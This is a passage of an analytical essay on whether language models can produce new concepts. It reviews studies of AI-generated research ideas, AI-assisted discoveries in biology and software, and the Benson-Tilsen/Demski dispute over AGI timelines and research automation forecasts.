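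The test encouraged the models to recombine what was in front of them, so the fact that they mostly did so is weaker support for the concept-generation objection than it looks. The models were instructed to find gaps across the papers, and anyone working from only half a dozen abstracts will tend to look for connections between them. The human authors had years of reading and failed experiments to draw on. The combinations weren't careless either. The model that sorted the ideas flagged only 0.1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as superficial, and rated them about as specific as the human ideas in identifying what was holding the research back.

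Language models are poor substitutes for expert reviewers of such ideas. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert read 30 pairs of ideas, each containing a generated idea and one already validated as novel. The expert chose the validated idea every time and judged none of the generated ones novel. In 25 of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 had chosen the generated idea. This is only one expert's opinion, and the researchers deliberately picked pairs the model had got wrong, but it suggests that a flywheel that used a model to judge novelty would reward the wrong ideas.

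*HindSight* (2026) compares generated ideas with papers that people later published. The higher a language model rated an idea's novelty, the less likely the idea was to match a later paper (a correlation of −0.29). The model may have given high ratings to ideas that were strange rather than original. But a very original idea might also go a long time without matching a later paper. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 work on inheritance until three of them independently got similar results in 1900.

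### Many answers, few ideas

Of the 4,000 ideas that Si's agent generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. This duplication makes repeated search much less effective, because it works best when the attempts are independent. If one idea in a thousand is excellent, 4,000 independent ideas have a 98% chance of including at least one, while 200 have an 18% chance.

Different models also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

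Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this software will rate any two answers to the same request as similar. They found that even answers expressing different ideas scored above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time. The original answers did so two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. With 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but others compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

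Neither of these studies measured how much people's answers would vary. Wenger and Kenett (2025) did so in *We're Different, We're the Same* using standard creativity tests and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

The models may be getting more alike as they improve. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when they listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer, and from about 0.34 to 0.32 on ordinary requests. Training on the same data, or on another model's output, could have this effect. So could laying out lists in the same way, because the paper compared each list as a whole.

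None of this shows that models can't have unusual ideas. They could already produce the pickpocket answer, though much less often than the river. Arnold's account depends on a way to draw out such answers and recognise the good ones. Prompting helps draw them out, but recognising the good ones is harder in a field without a verifier, since most rare answers are rare because they are bad.

### The record in natural science

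In February 2025, a LessWrong post titled "Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?" followed up on a recent essay in which Cole Wyeth argued that language models had never done anything important. Abram Demski had already offered a possible example of a novel insight in the discussion of Wyeth's essay, though he had heard it second-hand. A chemist couldn't get one step in making a compound to work and found no help online. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had copied it, but he searched again and couldn't find it.

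Demski concluded only that the model had learned enough about cause and effect to generalise from loosely related chemistry. He names neither the chemist nor the compound, so nobody can check his story. If the story is true, the chemist supplied the question and the test, and the model supplied the idea. Later cases are much better documented, and asking who supplied the question, the test and the idea helps in judging them too.

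Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory results on three problems. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Under expert guidance, selected candidates acted against particular lines of cancer cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats this result as more than a plausible suggestion but much less than a treatment that works in patients. For liver fibrosis, the system proposed new drug targets, and experiments on small laboratory-grown pieces of human liver tissue gave good results.

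The third problem is the most relevant to originality. A virus that infects bacteria has a head, which holds its DNA, and usually a tail, which attaches to particular bacteria. Researchers were studying pieces of DNA that make their own heads and turn up in many species. They had discovered, but not yet published, that these pieces use tails from a variety of viruses. When they asked Co-Scientist how the pieces came to exist in so many species, it proposed the explanation they had found. In Benson-Tilsen's terms this could be an originary idea, although people had it first. But the question strongly hinted at the answer, because tails are the obvious place to look when something has a head and needs a tail to enter a cell.

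On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in which AI did more of the work. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers had about 950 AI agents search a huge database of DNA. The agents worked mostly by themselves and found a system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The company's experts don't know what the new system does.

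The history of CRISPR shows how much may remain to be done. In 1987 Japanese researchers described its repeated sequences in a bacterium but couldn't say what they were for. In the early 2000s Francisco Mojica noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and he suggested that bacteria use them as a record of past infections. Experiments confirmed this in 2007. Anthropic's agents have done something comparable to the 1987 work, with the advantage of already knowing about CRISPR, so they could notice a resemblance.

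MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports the objection that such a system shouldn't be called the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools. That is a reasonable point about credit, and it applies to most human discoverers too. It doesn't settle whether the AI contributed an idea that people didn't already have.

*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast using language models, automated reasoning and a robotic laboratory. With little human help, it recommends experiments, evaluates the results and also chooses some of the biological questions.

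| Case | Who chose the question | Who had the idea | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for leukaemia | Researchers | Co-Scientist, with experts selecting from its list | Researchers, on cancer cells |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | Researchers | Co-Scientist | Researchers, on laboratory-grown tissue |
| DNA that borrows viruses' tails | Researchers | Researchers, then Co-Scientist independently | Researchers |
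| Enzymes resembling CRISPR | Researchers set the search | Claude agents noticed the system | Function still unknown |
| Yeast biology | The AI system, within a subject people chose | The AI system | The automated laboratory |

Models clearly supplied useful ideas in several of these cases, which answers the 2025 question with a yes. But none of the ideas obviously needed a new concept. Matching an existing drug to an existing disease, for example, is a very clear example of combination. These cases are also selected successes. Google scored Co-Scientist's hypotheses on 203 research goals with an automatic tournament, but reports laboratory tests for only three problems.

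Researchers can sometimes check a claim with little effort before doing laboratory work. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tests claims about radiation biology from the AI system KOSMOS against simple null models, which show what chance alone would produce. If the claim is that twelve genes predict how patients respond to radiotherapy, for example, a researcher can check whether twelve randomly chosen genes predict the response equally well. This kind of check can expose a false pattern, but it can't show that a real pattern matters.

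### Where discovery has sped up

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks at total rates of discovery, which avoids the problem of selected successes. If AI is making many more discoveries possible, the totals should start to rise faster, whoever gets the credit.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers might exploit. People reported 9 in cURL, a widely used data-transfer program, in all of 2025, and 36 by 24 June 2026. Reports for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Most of the increase for both programs came from reports that credited AI or a company that uses it. But many of the flaws were minor, and the number that attackers were known to exploit grew much more slowly.

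METR found a probable increase in mathematics, but it was difficult to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers online in July, compared with 377 in January, but the count doesn't measure their quality. AI had helped settle three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR's data end in August, so they don't include the autumn's results.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running optimisation records, including the strength of a chess program, the compression of a large file and the time needed to train a small language model. AI contributed five improvements to the language-model record, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The only change to the chess program that credited a language model made it 0.6% faster.

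This last result counts against the view that models lack only feedback, because most of these records have an automatic score. For example, a chess program can play 20,000 games against a fixed opponent to test whether a change helped. But people had been working on some of these records for many years, so the easy improvements may be gone. METR also suggests that people spend far more on finding vulnerabilities than on these records, and that AI companies keep their own improvements secret. Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing flaws. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expects some mistakes remain.

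The note also quotes several accounts of models making discoveries after very general requests from people without specialist training. METR warns that expertise can still come in through the choice of problem, the model's training or the checking of the answer. All three are easier when looking for a software flaw than when developing a theory of disease.

### Missing feedback or missing concepts

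Past science has examples of each problem without the other. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but geologists had no good way to test the idea, and most rejected it until studies of the sea floor in the 1960s. Astronomers after Le Verrier had the opposite problem with Mercury. They could measure its orbit well enough to reject wrong explanations, but they didn't come up with general relativity, as Einstein later did.

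One experiment with language models comes close to separating the two. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built software that turns a model's written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. The 2024 agent didn't have this feedback. The two tasks were to improve the training of a small model on mathematics problems and to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible.

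Feedback helped a lot at first. When models were given earlier ideas and their scores, ten rounds of search raised accuracy on the first task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford graduate class. The winning approach removed parts of the standard training method and tuned the settings carefully. On the second task, search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. However, the human record was 2.1 minutes, and two of the three models soon stopped improving.

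Si's team also used the scores to train a model to propose ideas through reinforcement learning. The average idea improved, but the best one didn't. On the second task, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end.

The concept-generation objection would predict this result, since more feedback led the model to repeat ideas it already had. But the feedback was seriously flawed, because an idea scored 0 if the software couldn't get it to run, and ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run. Training therefore pushed the model toward ideas that were easy to implement, even if harder ones were better. The human record is also a poor comparison, because it came from a long public competition in which people built on one another's improvements.

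A better experiment would vary only the amount of feedback. Researchers could give one model 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 experiments on a problem, and give skilled people as many of the same experiments as they can use. If feedback is the main limit, the model's best ideas should keep improving as it gets more. If the model lacks concepts, its progress should level off while people with no more feedback than the model continue to improve. The comparison with people is needed because the model's progress could also level off if there were nothing left to find.

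Researchers could also make mathematics more like biology by taking a model that proves hard theorems, withholding the proof checker during training and testing, and letting the model submit one draft a week to a reviewer who is wrong a tenth of the time. If its results became as ordinary as the research ideas in Si's studies, feedback would explain most of the difference between the fields. In either experiment, experts who don't know where the ideas came from should also judge whether the best ones needed a new concept, because a higher score could come entirely from better combinations of existing concepts.

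Even a perfect version of these tests would leave out a case in which the two explanations are hard to separate. Before Mojica, nobody would have scored bacterial DNA by how well it matched viral DNA, because that measure only made sense once someone suspected that bacterial DNA might contain a record of past infections. A more general score, whether bacteria survived viral attacks, would have been available earlier. Dairy companies had long selected bacteria this way, and some of those bacteria survived because of CRISPR. The companies got hardier cultures, but selection alone couldn't show them how the defence worked.

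## What the dispute implies for forecasts

AI developers might reach very advanced AI the way the dairy companies got hardier bacteria, by keeping whatever works. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, told Benson-Tilsen that breeders of farm animals similarly succeed while knowing almost nothing about what goes on inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen answers in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already refined, while AI developers have nothing comparable to start from. If they could breed from computer copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

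### How many ideas are missing

Benson-Tilsen expects people to build the first AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence. People already have some such ideas, including gradient descent (the gradual adjustment of weights), search and universal computation, but he doesn't know how many more they need. Some ideas can only come after others, so hiring more researchers speeds up progress very little.

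He suggested starting a forecast from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of events to happen at a steady average rate. If new ideas arrive at random at an average of *λ* a year, and AGI needs *k* more of them, the chance of having them all within *t* years is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*λt*) × (1 + *λt* + (*λt*)²/2! + … + (*λt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

The table uses two invented rates to show how much depends on *k*.

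| Ideas still missing | Chance within 10 years at one idea a decade | Chance within 10 years at two ideas a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |

Two people who disagree only about whether one idea is missing or five can therefore make forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 150. Benson-Tilsen doesn't know *k*, so he spreads his probability over a long period. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the 45 years after that, with a median near 2075. He called these "butt-numbers", and said he gave even the 3–10% partly because he might be wrong about how AI works.

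At the start of *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Abram Demski put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at around 50 to 60%. He described superintelligence as AI that can do almost anything better than people can. He was willing to call the fairly general systems of 2025 "AGI", but Benson-Tilsen wasn't, so Benson-Tilsen's "AGI" has to be compared with Demski's "superintelligence".

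Demski thought developers had much less left to find than Benson-Tilsen thought, and that they were finding it faster. He counted two big changes of method in recent years, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, or about one every two years. At that rate, the formula gives a 92% chance of at least one more within five years and a 71% chance of at least two. By the end of the dialogue he had lowered his forecast to about 30%. He had concluded that it depended on either one or two more changes being enough, or scaling alone being enough before the money ran out around 2028, and he wasn't sure of either.

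Demski also had a reason to expect superintelligence either soon or not for a long time. Vladimir Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, a pace nobody can pay for much beyond 2030. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, progress slows and current methods look less promising, so Demski's yearly probability falls sharply. He didn't expect scaling alone to be enough, though. If nothing changed by July 2030 except the size of training runs, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance.

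Carl Shulman, another AI forecaster, has argued along similar lines that the yearly chance of reaching AGI is unusually high while developers are increasing computing power so quickly. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this would follow if developers were scaling up everything AGI needs. He doesn't think they are, because they have added very few people who do original thinking about intelligence.

The two forecasts are far apart, but it will take a long time for events to show which is better. Demski's original 50% chance over five years averages about 13% a year, and Benson-Tilsen's 3–10% averages at most about 1% a year. Even at Demski's original rate, there was about an 80% chance that superintelligence would not arrive in the year and a half after the dialogue. Its absence in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against that forecast and almost none against his revised one. The numbers are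 also rough. Demski said his median tended to be decades away after he had talked to Benson-Tilsen and only years away after he had talked to Kokotajlo.

### From more tasks to novel tasks

Benson-Tilsen tried to reconstruct the argument behind forecasts of short timelines. In his version, AI systems keep performing tasks they couldn't perform before. They may still do much worse on truly novel tasks, but the trend will continue, so current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too. He asked what justified this induction and rejected "obviously" as an answer.

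Benson-Tilsen drew an analogy with someone who sees carriages drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. The person is right about the trend, since vehicles did become enormously more powerful, but other inventions had to replace the horses. Benson-Tilsen likewise expects AI to keep improving, but only with ideas that nobody has yet.

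Demski first argued that models had improved from elementary-school writing with GPT-1 to graduate level with Claude 3 Opus, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that humans wrote the models' training text, so stopping near that level would not be a coincidence. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

He then argued that changes in training method had raised the limit set by imitating human text. Training on human ratings raises it to what people can recognise as good, and training with automatic checks raises it to whatever a program can test, which may be far beyond human ability. This is a much better answer, and the mathematics of 2026 supports it for proofs, but not for definitions, because no program can yet test a definition's worth.

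Demski compared the situation to water rising behind a dam, already several feet deep. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water had come from another dam upstream, which represented human text and whose gates were now fully open. Demski thought this flood would burst a second dam when AI began to combine and apply all the research people had already published.

In his essay Benson-Tilsen also describes a "missing update". When a language model does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought. They should also conclude that the task needs less general intelligence than they thought. Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the induction. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views: that novelty is only the hard end of a single scale, and that it takes a separate ability. If models are equally likely to pass more exams under both views, a thousand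 more passed exams leave the split at 50–50. An event that is more likely under one view can change the split. If this year's proofs had an 80% chance under the single-scale view and a 40% chance under the separate-ability view, the split becomes 67–33 in favor of the single-scale view.

So the induction has to start from tasks that were already fairly novel. In 2025 Demski's models failed at theorems slightly outside the textbooks, and in 2026 models proved famous open conjectures. This was real progress towards novelty, as he predicted. Theory building has no comparable series of results to extrapolate from. Forecasting it from the proofs assumes that it differs from proving conjectures only in degree, which Benson-Tilsen denies.

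### Trying again, and "we just need X"

Mateusz, who attended their live debate, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole, because each time Benson-Tilsen names a weakness and Demski suggests a fix, another weakness appears. Mateusz argued that since nobody has a theory that covers all the weaknesses, Demski should expect more that nobody has named. Demski answered that this is fatal in AI safety, where the first missed problem may kill everyone, but not in capability research, where developers can fail and try again as often as they like.

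That is correct but incomplete. Mateusz replied that unlimited retries make success likely eventually, but the claim under discussion was a 60% chance by 2030. If a single underlying cause keeps producing the weaknesses, developers could fix dozens of them without fixing the cause. Benson-Tilsen makes a related objection to the argument that somebody will surely find whatever is missing because so many people are looking. The argument may be a good reason to expect AGI one day, but he says people are wrong to use it to show that the understanding already exists.

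In a comment on the dialogue, a reader proposed that long-term memory and continual learning were almost the only things missing, since a model's weights stop changing once training ends. Benson-Tilsen called this another case of "we just need X". He thinks such proposals sound convincing because people imagine themselves without memory, then with it, and notice how much better they would think. But memory would help them because the rest of their mind is already there to use it, so adding memory to a language model might not have the same effect. He is right that the inference is unsafe, but adding memory could still work. Developers can find out by building it, which is Demski's point about retries.

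Cole Wyeth argued in the comments that Benson-Tilsen had chosen the wrong weakness, and that the plainest evidence against short timelines was that models were bad at getting things done. Claude couldn't run a vending-machine business sensibly, and Wyeth thought a high-school student would do better. If models became competent agents, he would give short timelines at least a 75% chance. When someone asked for a test, he said that time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind.

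METR's estimates reached that range early in 2026. His condition looks largely met, though he could argue that METR's tasks aren't "realistic", since they are tidier than most real work. Benson-Tilsen had never accepted that condition. He wrote in the same thread that he wouldn't be very surprised if self-driving cars, other robots and AI vending-machine managers worked soon, because he didn't see such competence as a strong sign that AGI was near.

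### Automating research without closing the gap

Demski gave a second argument for a short forecast, which doesn't require AI to be creative at the start. Models could take over the laborious parts of AI research, leaving human researchers more time to think. Researchers would then find new methods faster, and one of those methods might supply whatever creativity the models lacked. If this works, Benson-Tilsen's forecast could be off by decades even if his assessment of every model built so far is correct.

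The usual objection is that bottlenecks limit the speed-up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent on programming. If AI cuts the programming to one day, the project takes 51 days and goes 1.96 times as fast. If better AI cuts the programming to a tenth of a day, the project takes 50.1 days, and the speed-up is still only about 2. If AI can't speed up a share *r* of the work, the project can never go more than 1/*r* times as fast. To make it go ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work.

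Benson-Tilsen agreed that automation would speed up the research that leads to AGI, but thought it unlikely to do so by much more than a factor of two. People with ten times as much free time wouldn't produce the ideas he has in mind ten times faster. He wrote that even an "epochal genius" has only a handful of them in a lifetime. He also didn't think the big laboratories were working on these ideas, and he gave their work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

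Demski replied that AI research has a backlog of ideas that nobody has had time to build. A professor might have a vision of how a mind works that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to turn into a program. If the idea took one year and AI cuts the 30 years to three weeks, the whole project goes about 29 times as fast. People could also see sooner which ideas fail, and so come up with better ones. That would undermine the bottleneck calculation, which assumes that the slow part stays as slow as before. But faster testing has this effect only if the experiments lead people towards the missing concept, and in the domino puzzle no number of quick failures would.

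Past advances in the field differ in how much they relied on new concepts. The transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, kept the attention mechanism that translation programs already used and dropped the recurrent network around it. Reasoning models combined language models with reinforcement learning, which is decades old. Both changes took good judgment about what to combine or remove, which fits Arnold and Demski's view. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information is harder to describe that way, because he found a way to measure information without regard to meaning. The −log *p* penalty in pretraining comes from that theory. An AI that tirelessly recombines existing ideas may well find the next step if it is like the transformer. If the next step instead needs a new concept, as Shannon's theory did, the AI may speed up the other work but not the discovery of that concept.

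Choosing which experiments to run takes research taste, and models have done poorly in direct tests of it. Neither of the models tested in Epoch AI's InnovationEval came close to matching the human technique. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests of open-ended AI research. Both tests used public models, and the laboratories have stronger ones.

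### The forecasts of November 2026

METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this, in the AI Futures Project's 10 November forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

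They forecast two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather have automated researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a SAR would arrive before 2029. In November, all of them thought a SAR would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

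They checked this with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a SAR in July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

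The 1.7-fold speed-up is more impressive than it looks, because the bottleneck formula makes it impossible unless AI speeds up at least 41% of the work. If AI affects exactly half of the work, it must make that half go nearly six times as fast. Lifland and colleagues also stress that speeding up total progress by 1.7 is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. But the figure rests on one company and a rough estimate. If AI's share of the speed-up stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4.

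The research-taste trend matters most for the dispute about novelty. In the median run that fits the speed-up, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. Lifland's group infers this from the pace of progress. The models in InnovationEval did much worse. The laboratories' unreleased models may explain some of the difference. But the speed-up may also come mostly from programming and running more experiments, in which case extending it as a trend in taste will give dates that are too early. Lifland's group looked for what their earlier model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

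Their forecasts have moved a lot in a year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's previous model had, largely because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The November shift thus came mainly from their estimate of the research speedup, which they had lowered a year before. Revising the estimate is an honest way to forecast, and it suggests that another surprising measurement could move the date again.

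Others also changed their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that should have told them little new. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025, Patel was known for arguing that models' inability to keep learning on the job would hold them back.

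Kapoor and colleagues published on the same day as the AI Futures Project but read the evidence differently. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But most tests of that automation use tasks that can be checked automatically, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. They also think that people and organisations will limit the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. If AI designs a drug in a week, for example, the clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Unlike most sceptics, they want to find out how to make the trials faster.

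Daniel Litt's change of mind concerns only mathematics. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts. He gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% confident of winning. By February 2026 he expected to lose. He wrote that before the autumn's proofs, so his reasons have become stronger since.

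### Which forecasts depend on novel thinking

People often quote these forecasts as if they were competing answers to one question. They depend on novel thinking to very different degrees.

| Forecast | Does it need AI with human-level novel thinking? |
|---|---|
| AI eliminates some millions of jobs (Benson-Tilsen expects this within ten years) | No |
| A company would sooner lay off its programmers than give up AI for coding | Very little, since most programs combine known methods |
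| Human institutions set the pace of AI's effects (Kapoor and colleagues) | Mostly no |
| A SAR in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | Not necessarily |
| AI matches the best mathematics papers of 2025 (Litt's bet) | Probably some, since such papers often introduce new ideas |
| TED-AI before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | Yes, unless theory building is one of the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows |
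| AGI, median near 2075 (Benson-Tilsen) | Yes, by definition |

The SAR is the least obvious case because its definition compares AI working without people to people working without AI. Human researchers without AI tools would be very slow by current standards, so a company might sensibly prefer a million fast, careful recombiners, even if they never formed a new concept. A SAR could therefore arrive in 2027 without contradicting Benson-Tilsen.

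The disagreement returns over what a SAR would lead to. Mowshowitz expects it to lead quickly to TED-AI or full superintelligence, because it can build better AI, which can then do the same. In terms of the table of missing ideas, he is right if *k* is zero or if a SAR can find the remaining ideas itself. If superintelligence needs two or three ideas like Shannon's and a SAR can't produce them, the loop will speed up the other work, but superintelligence won't arrive until people find those ideas. METR's 1.7 can't distinguish these cases, because it measures how fast Anthropic is improving the kind of system it already builds. Benson-Tilsen said in 2025 that he was making almost no claim about that speed.

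The forecasters disagree less about what to do than their dates suggest. Benson-Tilsen and Demski both want AGI research to stop. Benson-Tilsen complains that people who work on AI risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years, leaving little money for slower projects, such as finding ways to raise human intelligence. Mowshowitz, whose dates are half a century earlier, says a good plan must not need more time than 2027 allows, and must still work if the crucial events come later.
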